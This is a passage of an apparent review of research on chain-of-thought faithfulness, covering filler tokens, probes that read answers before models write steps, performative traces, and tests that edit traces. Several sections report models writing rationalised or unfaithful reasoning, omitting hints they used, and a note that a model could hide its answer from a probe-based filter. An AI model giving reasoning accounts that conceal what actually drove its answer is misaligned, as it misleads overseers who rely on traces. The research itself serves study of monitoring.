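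In a further experiment, fine-tuning on long traces from DeepSeek's R1 produced the most accurate answers in all but one of the models tested, and fine-tuning on the short correct traces produced the least accurate. Human readers, however, found the short traces more helpful for understanding the model's conclusion, rating them 4.86 out of 5 and the R1 traces 3.31. The two kinds of trace differ in length as well as content, so this comparison can't show which difference helped the models.

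### Dots in place of steps

Researchers can also remove all meaning from a trace by replacing it with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. The network still processes each dot through every layer and can compute with the resulting activations.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small, 34-million-parameter model on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model has to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when we add each digit position separately and keep only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which ends in 0. On lists of 12 numbers, the model got 100% right when it had dots before the answer and 66%, near chance, when it had to answer immediately.

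The dots help because the work splits into independent parts. Each dot can add one pair, a later layer can search for a third number that completes it, and the answer position can check whether any search succeeded. But the model learned this only when half its training examples contained written traces that listed the sums of pairs separately. A model trained on dots alone scored about 71% on a slightly longer version, no better than answering at once. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach the model to use dots either.

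Dots also have a theoretical limit. They let a network do more work in parallel, but they don't let it feed a result back to its first layer, as a written number does. Pfau and colleagues note that a network with any reasonable number of dots can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, whereas a long enough written trace can take it beyond that class. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a sharper result for parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. In an idealised type of transformer, a written trace needs a number of tokens proportional to the length of the string, while a trace made of dots needs more than any polynomial in that length.

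Commercial models from before 2024 didn't benefit from filler tokens, but newer ones do, without any special training. Greenblatt's 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition maths problems when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61% with filler. When the task was to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could read both numbers from the activations at the filler positions, and then their sum just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

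To check whether the model used this information, they paired questions such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", with different facts but the same number to add. They copied the activations at 100 dots from one question into the other. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases.

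In the same study, each intermediate value in a written trace appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it, while with filler the values were spread over many positions, in the order the network would compute them in a single pass. This suggests that filler gives the model more room for its usual internal computation rather than acting as a hidden written derivation.

Filler can improve a model's results even when the model doesn't use it to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the best kind of filler depended on the model, the task and the worked examples in the prompt. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without worked examples, filler helped even if the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the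 question. The model can't have used those positions to work on the problem in that case, but the filler may have changed how it distributed its attention. Neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning produced a benefit from filler that lasted after training.

These results make it more plausible that the swapped traces in the maze experiments let the network do more computation. But the small 3SUM models couldn't learn to use dots without suitable written examples, which the maze models didn't have. Valmeekam and colleagues did not examine their models' activations, so the mechanism remains unknown.

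### Approximate retrieval or reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the maze, iGSM and question-answering studies, thinks that reasoning models mostly perform "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that this falls between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace works like mumbling to jog your memory. The words needn't describe any reasoning as long as they make a good answer more likely.

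Kambhampati and colleagues express a version of this idea as an inequality. If T is the task prompt and A is some added text, then A is useful when

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

and training teaches the model to write such an A for itself. They call this speculative, and the inequality doesn't separate retrieval from calculation. In the baker's problem, "3 × 12 = 36" makes a correct answer more likely whether it jogs a memory or supplies a number for the next step.

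In iGSM, models trained on correct traces solved long problems far more often than the model trained on answers alone, so Kambhampati's other claim, that describing a solution step by step is much harder for a language model than guessing the answer, doesn't hold there. Related words alone weren't enough to help, since swapped traces didn't help despite using the same format and the same kind of vocabulary.

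Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismissed the critical papers from the summer of 2025 when Quanta Magazine asked about them. He was referring in particular to an Apple study, which found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on some puzzles. Bubeck attributed the collapse to a quirk in how developers had trained those models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

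His reply may well be right about Apple's results, but it doesn't address the swapped-trace experiments. Those researchers trained or fine-tuned their own models to find out what kinds of trace can help, so a flaw in an old commercial model can't explain their results. A better reason for caution is that their models are small, and the advantage of swapped traces had already disappeared in Qwen3-8B. The filler results show the opposite trend, with newer models benefiting more from meaningless tokens than older ones did.

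The best evidence for Bubeck's side is that reasoning models now solve open problems in mathematics, such as the unit distance problem. A model can't retrieve a whole proof that nobody had written, and a proof has to be valid at every step. Retrieval could still supply many of the pieces. Kambhampati, who calls these "wondrous times", doesn't dispute the achievement.

However, a valid proof doesn't guarantee a valid trace. The swapped-trace models also gave correct paths, in which every move was legal, after writing out a search of some other maze. But the trace for a research proof is unlikely to play no part in the computation, because the proof presumably needs far more dependent steps than a network can do in one pass. Some of the text in the trace must then have carried intermediate results, though the shuffled iGSM traces show that text can do this without forming readable steps.

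## Steps written after the answer is already settled

A language model may be able to answer an easy question before it writes anything, and still write a page of steps because it was trained to. Researchers look for such cases by comparing when they can read the answer inside the model with when the trace reveals it.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

To build a linear probe, researchers run a model on many questions, record its activations x at one position, and sort them by the answer the model later gave. In a simple version, the probe is the difference between two averages:

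w = (average x before a "yes") − (average x before a "no")

A new question gets a high score if its activations point in the direction of w. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. A network normally turns the activations of its last layer into token probabilities by normalising them and multiplying by a matrix W. The logit lens does the same with the activations h of an earlier layer ℓ:

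p = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ))

The result is roughly what the network would predict if it stopped at that layer. This prediction is only for the next token, so the lens can miss an answer that the network has computed but won't write next.

Researchers can also cut the trace short and make the model answer immediately. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this after every sentence. If further sentences did not change the answer, the researchers took the rest of the trace to be post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the answer was already settled.

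Reasoning models use a special marker to end their thinking, and inserting it early is meant to force an answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that this doesn't always stop the reasoning. The model may continue it in the part meant for the answer, so an "early" answer can include later reasoning. Even when the model does stop, the early answer shows only the answer it would give at that point, which it might have revised with more reasoning.

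### Answers that a probe can read before the first step

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used difference-of-averages probes on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probes read the activations at the final colon, before the model wrote anything.

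The table shows each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random question the model went on to answer "yes" higher than a random one it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5.

| Questions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logic | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
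| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The AUC is above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 cases. These probes predict the model's own answer, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 2B got only 77.2% of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that only detected the correct answer could not have come close to an AUC of 0.997.

The probes did worst on logic, where three of the five models gained at least 10 percentage points from writing steps. That makes sense if those models work out the answer while they write. But the models also gained 7 to 11 points on sports, where the probes' AUC was mostly above 0.9, so a probe can predict the answer before the steps are written even when writing them helps.

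Cox and colleagues tested whether the probe direction w influences the answer by steering models towards the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly. At every token after the prompt, they replaced the activations x with x + αw, where α sets the strength and direction of the push. The models often changed their answers. An equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w changed up to about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model had broken down and was guessing. Steering along w changed more answers in every comparison.

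In one sports example, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. The steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation because the model invents a false premise that supports its answer. In the sense used earlier, a confabulated step could also be true. In other cases, the answer changed even though the premises stayed true. In one puzzle, limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the model had to judge whether the statement "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. The steered model repeated that limes are the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible.

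GPT-5-mini sorted the traces that led to a wrong answer after steering. In a random sample of 200, it gave these labels:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | 5 (sound) | 40 (non-entailment) |
| At least one false premise | 47 (confabulation) | 108 (hallucination) |

More than half the traces were muddled, and this share grew as the steering got stronger. The labels are also rough. When GPT-5-mini sorted the traces again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, and the five "sound" labels must be mistakes, because sound reasoning can't lead to a wrong answer.

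Cox and colleagues argue that w represents an answer that the model has already settled on. They point to the limes example and others like it, where the answer changed although the written steps still supported the original one. However, they steered the tokens of the final answer as well as the trace, so they may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it by stopping the steering just before the answer. In the Messi example, steering may instead have changed what the network retrieved about Messi, and the model may then have reasoned normally from a false fact.

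The result may not apply to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the random push did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models do most of their reasoning in the trace.

### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

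The researchers tried to predict the model's final answer at successive points in each trace, using a probe, a forced early answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and either named the answer reached or reported that there wasn't one yet.

Probes that read a single token barely beat guessing, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports that the best attention probe was right 87.98% of the time on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions in the trace. The best single-token probe was right 31.85% of the time.

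On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference in how steeply the accuracy curves rise. If the probe's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% over a trace and the monitor's from 40% to 100%, the difference would be 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A difference near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became readable inside the network.

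| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. In smaller models trained on R1's output, the answer to an MMLU-Redux question tended to become readable later, presumably because the question was harder for them.

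When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had assigned over 90% probability to the model's final answer before the trace began. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, and Goodfire adds that the word does not imply deception.

Another example shows that a confident probe reading can still change. The question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who had stopped the model before that step would have called the rest of its trace performative.

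Phrases such as "wait" also carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. These traces had 0.020 changes of direction (such as backtracking or a sudden realisation) per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. If such phrases were only a habit of style, we would expect similar rates. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when a "wait" appeared and when the probe shifted. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS they tended to come before shifts.

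If a model settles on its answer early, stopping it there should lose little accuracy. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy. *Drop the Act* describes a training method that uses a similar probe to filter out traces with many steps after the model has committed to an answer. The method aims to make traces shorter and more faithful, but a model could also satisfy the filter by representing its answer in a way the probe can't read.

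### Timing the answer at every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues compared when a model commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its text. They tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

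They sorted the disagreements into five overlapping types, and 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which they describe as text that continues after the model has settled on its answer. But their test only requires the correct option's probability to change by less than 0.02, not to be high. A step could qualify because the correct option had come up in the text, even if its probability stayed near zero.

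In a sample of 1,704 confabulated steps, the average probability was 0.85, so most of that sample probably came after commitment. But about 85% of all confabulated steps came from traces in which the model did not commit two or more steps before writing the answer, so the 58.0% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of disagreements that come after commitment.

The lens also tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer at the start and then writes 20 steps to support it, the lens shows no commitment and the text never reaches the correct answer, so every step counts as agreement between the two. The lens may register an answer only when the model is about to write it. In one maths problem, a model derived a lower bound of 16 while the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the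 minimum was 16.

Some of the differences in scores seem to reflect format more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, every model had either about 90% agreement or less than 26%, and models from the same family fell into both groups. On ProsQA, a planning task about invented creatures such as the "wumpus", agreement was below 37% for every model. Li and colleagues conclude that these models commit long before the trace reaches the answer. But the models they tested without a trace got almost none of these problems right, so the answer is very unlikely to have been settled before they started writing. The lens may partly be picking up fragments of invented names that recur throughout the text.

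Li and colleagues tested whether the text of confabulated steps matters by replacing one such step in each of 1,733 traces with text of the same length from a different trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing another step in the same trace lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so the confabulated steps mattered less than others, but replacing any single step had little effect. The effect was larger on PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises with closely linked steps, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

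The model may also be using the text it writes after commitment to check its answer. Li and colleagues argue against this, because the answer never changed during the 1,704 steps they examined. But they selected steps where the answer's probability was nearly constant, so that result was almost guaranteed. A check can also leave the answer unchanged, as when someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total.

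*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models strongly favoured one answer from the start, they mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace. Unfaithful traces were more common when the initial preference was weak. Settling early and writing an unfaithful trace therefore tended to happen on different questions, which is another reason to treat timing and faithfulness separately.

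### Two opposite questions, one answer

We can also find evidence of unreported causes without looking inside the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, in separate conversations, pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, so at least one of its explanations must be wrong.

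In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no". It answered "no" 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second.

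The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question overall, and it did worse on the question where this leaning gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
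| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

All these models date from 2024 or 2025. The lowest rate, Claude's, corresponds to two pairs. It rose slightly when Claude could think for up to 64,000 tokens, because Claude then invented reasons for some answers instead of saying, as it had before, that it lacked the information. In earlier versions of the study the rates ran from 3.2% to 19.6%, and they fell considerably as the researchers removed ambiguous pairs.

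A model may also recall different facts when the wording changes, and actually derive each answer from them. This could explain about half of the unfaithful pairs, in which the facts changed between the two questions but the style of argument didn't. In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs per model, only the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect the leaning towards "yes" or "no" before the model began its trace.

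### Hints that the trace leaves out

In another behavioural test, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint deliberately added to steer the model to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a well-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. After reinforcement learning had taught a model to exploit hints, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

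In *Lie to Me* (March 2026), Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%.

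| Model | Acknowledged, according to the second method | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

These figures don't show that models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, with 39% in one and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Young tested no proprietary models, so we can't infer from these results how the leading systems of 2026 behave.

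The kind of hint also mattered. The models' traces acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was attributed to a professor, and only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final replies that users see. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

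A trace that omits the hint has left out an important cause, but its other steps may still have contributed to the answer. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since almost any extra sentence can change a close decision. A stricter test would compare traces that reach the same wrong answer to the same question, some written with the hint and some without. If readers couldn't tell the two groups apart, the traces would meet the criterion for confabulation set out earlier. Examining the network's internal workings can also help. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 circuit analysis by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that a model took its answer directly from the prompt and not from its written steps.

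### How a known answer could select the steps

None of these experiments compared the steps with word frequencies in a training corpus, so their connection to co-occurrence is an inference. Worked solutions usually lead to the answer they give, which makes a settled answer a strong cue to the steps that should come before it. Write s for a possible next step, q for the question and a for the settled answer. By Bayes' rule,

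P(s | q, a) ∝ P(s | q) × P(a | q, s)

Once the answer is settled, the probability of writing a given step depends on how likely the step is given the question alone and how often it leads to that answer. A model that chooses steps this way can write a false one if it fits the question and usually accompanies the answer.

Suppose a network is judging whether "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible, and that "soccer player" is normally 1,000 times as likely as "basketball player" after "Lionel Messi is a". Suppose also that 99.99% of solutions end in "plausible" when the player and the action belong to the same sport, but only 0.01% do when they belong to different sports. If the network has already settled on "plausible", that answer favours "basketball player" by about 10,000 to 1. This outweighs the 1,000 to 1 preference for "soccer player", so the false premise becomes about ten times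 as likely as the true one. The prompts in the steering experiment also included four worked examples in a fixed pattern, which gave the model a template to fill in.

This would rarely cause problems in training, because an answer the network can reach early is usually right and the steps that go with it are usually true. Problems would appear when something else fixes the answer, such as steering, a hint, or a general bias towards "no".

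A maths example from Arcuschin and colleagues appears to include a step written after the answer was settled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, was asked to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 that failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. The model may have written the phrase because it is common before conclusions of this kind. The researchers did not test whether the model had settled on n = 1 beforehand.

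A model that already knows the answer can still derive it properly, just as a student who sees at once that the baker has 16 rolls left can still write out a correct calculation. To test whether models rely more on co-occurrence once the answer is settled, researchers could find the point in OLMo 2's traces where the model commits to an answer, then use STIM to score the tokens before and after it against the training corpus. If the model does rely more on co-occurrence, the scores should rise after that point, even when the steps before and after it are equally difficult.

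## Testing whether written steps matter by changing them

Researchers test whether a model's answer depended on the steps it wrote by changing the text of a trace and letting the model continue. Knowing when the model settled on its answer isn't enough to tell. Lanham and colleagues put together the standard set of these tests in 2023. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text and replaced it with filler tokens. How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. Rewording made little difference, so the models didn't seem to be storing information in their exact choice of words.

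Each test compares the answers that follow the original trace T with those that follow an altered trace T′. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a careful test samples several continuations of each. One way to measure the effect is

E = ½ Σₐ |P(a | q, T) − P(a | q, T′)|

where q is the question and the sum runs over all possible answers a. E is 0 if the change makes no difference and 1 if the two traces never lead to the same answer. Suppose a model that has written the baker's calculation answers 16 in 95% of continuations and 17 in the other 5%. After we change the written 36 to 37, it answers 16 in 40% and 17 in 60%. The effect is ½ × (0.55 + 0.55) = 0.55, so the step is load-bearing, but the model often gets to 16 some other way.

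### Removing steps

The simplest change is to cut the trace short, as in the early-answer tests above. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the steps before the cut were unnecessary. Koh and colleagues also found that the model may go on reasoning after the cut.

The same problem appears in *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), which gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, followed by "Therefore, the answer is:". Most models did just as well as when they could continue an uncut solution, while the small Ministral 3B fell from 78% to 63%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps before answering, so we can conclude from its score that it could restore the steps, but not whether it could have answered correctly without them.

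Deleting a single step is harder to interpret. If we delete "3 × 12 = 36" and everything after it from the baker's trace, the model will probably write the same line again and answer 16, so the deletion seems to have no effect even if the model needed the line. To avoid this, a researcher can use resampling, which means having the model write the step again many times, keeping the versions whose content differs from the original, and comparing the answers that follow.

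If we delete the line that gives 36 but keep the next one, "36 − 20 = 16", the number 36 is still in the model's input. Long traces often repeat a fact several times, so removing one copy at a time can make every copy look unnecessary.

Some steps may really be unnecessary. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step decorative if it has minimal causal effect on the answer. It reports many such steps in long traces, including some in which the model appeared to be checking its own work. This fits the finding by Li and colleagues that replacing one step after the model had committed to an answer hardly affected accuracy.

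A decorative step isn't necessarily a confabulated one, since it may still report the internal computation accurately.

### Inserting an error

Aravindan and Kejriwal also put an error in one equation of the partial solution. The table shows how often some of the models then reached the correct answer on 100 problems each.

| Model | Correct partial solution | One wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
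| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The continuations suggest that the large models check the written steps and correct errors in them, although at first they seem to ignore the steps while the small models depend on them. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives half of them away. The altered solution had 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27. In another problem, the altered solution had $40 − $7 = $89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated the amount as $33 and pointed out the mistake. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the solution and correct any errors, then used $33 without mentioning the $89.

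Gemini and Mistral Large gave the right answer because they read the wrong number and didn't accept it. The errors were often easy to spot (one solution had 9 × 4 = 15), and the models were continuing a solution from the dataset, which they may treat differently from one they wrote themselves.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, looked more closely at what happens after an error. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, add three-digit numbers in stages, so a trace for 252 + 175 would be 252 + 100 = 352, 352 + 70 = 422, 422 + 5 = 427. They put 256 such traces into the same format, changed a number in one step and let the model finish. They sorted 60 of the resulting traces by hand, and a language model sorted 3,072.

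The second column shows how each kind of continuation might look if the altered trace contains 352 + 70 = 822, and the last two columns show how common each kind was across all the edits.

| What the model does | Possible continuation | Answer | Sorted by hand | Sorted by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly corrects the error | "Wait, 352 + 70 = 422" | 427 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carries the error through | "822 + 5 = 827" | 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
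| Adds a step that cancels the error | "822 − 400 + 5 = 427" | 427 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Keeps the error but gives the right answer | "822 + 5 = 827. So the sum is 427" | 427 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Only 2 of the 60 traces sorted by hand carried the error through to the end. Someone who checked only the final answers would treat the other 58 alike and conclude that the written steps hardly mattered. But in 44 of them, the model had found and corrected the error. In the remaining 14, it seems to have had the answer already and either ignored the steps or changed them to fit. In one trace, the altered text had 500 instead of 100, and the model continued "252 + 500 − 325" to get back to 427. There is no reason to calculate 252 + 175 that way without already having the answer.

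Even an open correction is ambiguous, because the model may have redone 352 + 70, or it may have already had the total, 427, and rejected 822 because it could not lead to that total. Kang and colleagues point out that visible rationalisation is good evidence that a trace is unfaithful, but reasonable-looking steps are much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

### When the edit changes the method

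In another experiment, Kang and colleagues checked only the number the model wrote immediately after an edit. If the trace has 511 + 30 = 541 and we change 511 to 611, a model that uses the written number should write 641. Averaged over five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

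Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had reached its answer independently of the trace. But the last addition was still in the text, so the model could also have recalculated the sum from it.

They then asked whether the model relies on the text until something looks wrong. In a transformer, attention determines how much information each position takes from each earlier one. They recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered traces, then forced it to use those patterns while reading an altered trace. The table shows the results for the second of the three additions.

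| Attention pattern while reading the altered trace | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Whatever the network chooses | 21.1% |
| Copied from other altered traces | 14.7% |
| Copied from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

The model follows the text when its attention patterns are copied from unaltered traces, but the low figure in the second row shows that copying patterns doesn't have this effect by itself. This suggests that the network normally uses the written number and shifts its attention away when the number doesn't fit. In a related test, the researchers changed the activations at one layer at a time without changing the text. The model mostly followed the change only when they made it in layers 5 to 19, perhaps because an earlier change leaves enough layers to detect the problem and a later one comes after the network has computed the next number.

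An ordinary edit can therefore make a step look less important than it was before the edit. Combining an altered trace with attention from an unaltered one could cause the opposite mistake, because it puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself and might activate a pathway it doesn't normally use. Most of the other steps showed the effect less clearly. Three-digit addition is also easy enough that the model may not need to write anything, and on harder problems it would have fewer ways to compensate for a wrong number.

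### Text that matters for reasons other than its meaning

If an edit changes the answer, the model must have used the text in some way, but not necessarily for its stated meaning. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested this by adding a false claim to correct solutions. In one problem, someone does 30 squats one day and 5 more each following day, which makes 45 on the fourth day. After the correct calculation, the researchers added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the problem so that the increase itself grew by 5 every day, and answered 60 rather than 4. The added sentence probably changed the answer, but 60 doesn't follow from anything in it.

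Rewording also tests whether written steps matter, but it should keep the meaning and change only the form. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by altering each model's own traces for problems that all nine could solve. They had another model reword everything written so far, or they changed only the latest step. Some single-step changes introduced a wrong calculation or a false mathematical fact, and others replaced the step with a Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated trace. They did this at five points in every trace, sampled eight continuations each time, and counted the model as robust if at least five of the eight were correct.

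The models nearly always recovered. When a paragraph about slavery in the United States replaced one step, a model wrote that this had nothing to do with its problem about a two-digit number, and carried on. Recovering made the traces longer. For QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, inserting Wikipedia text added 167% on average, while a wrong step added 16%. A model that ignored the trace would have had no reason to write more. At least for these models, the unchanged answers are therefore better evidence that the models repaired their reasoning than that the written steps had no effect on the answers.

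On the maths problems, rewording lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including false statements. Von Recum and colleagues think this happened because rewording removed expressions of doubt. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning. That share rose after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After rewording, it fell to about 8%, and several models then wrote traces about 60% shorter. The models seem to have copied the confident style of the reworded text and checked their work less.

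The comparison isn't quite even, because rewording affected the whole trace so far, while the other changes affected only one step. But a second experiment also suggests that doubt matters. When the opening of an unrelated trace was inserted early in the model's own trace on logic problems, adding "Wait" after the inserted text raised the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points. "Wait" contains no information about the problem, so it must have helped by changing what the model did next.

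Von Recum and colleagues also let one model finish another's altered trace. The smallest model did little better with traces from QwQ-32B (67.1%) than with its own (65.3%), while QwQ-32B reached 97.1% with the small model's traces. They altered the traces 30% of the way through, so most of the work remained. On these problems, the quality of the early steps mattered much less than the ability of the model that continued from them.

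### When a model has to write steps down

Some problems take more sequential steps than a network can do without writing, because it can return a result to its first layer only as a written token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this limit to define a measure of how much step-by-step work a network can do without writing it down.

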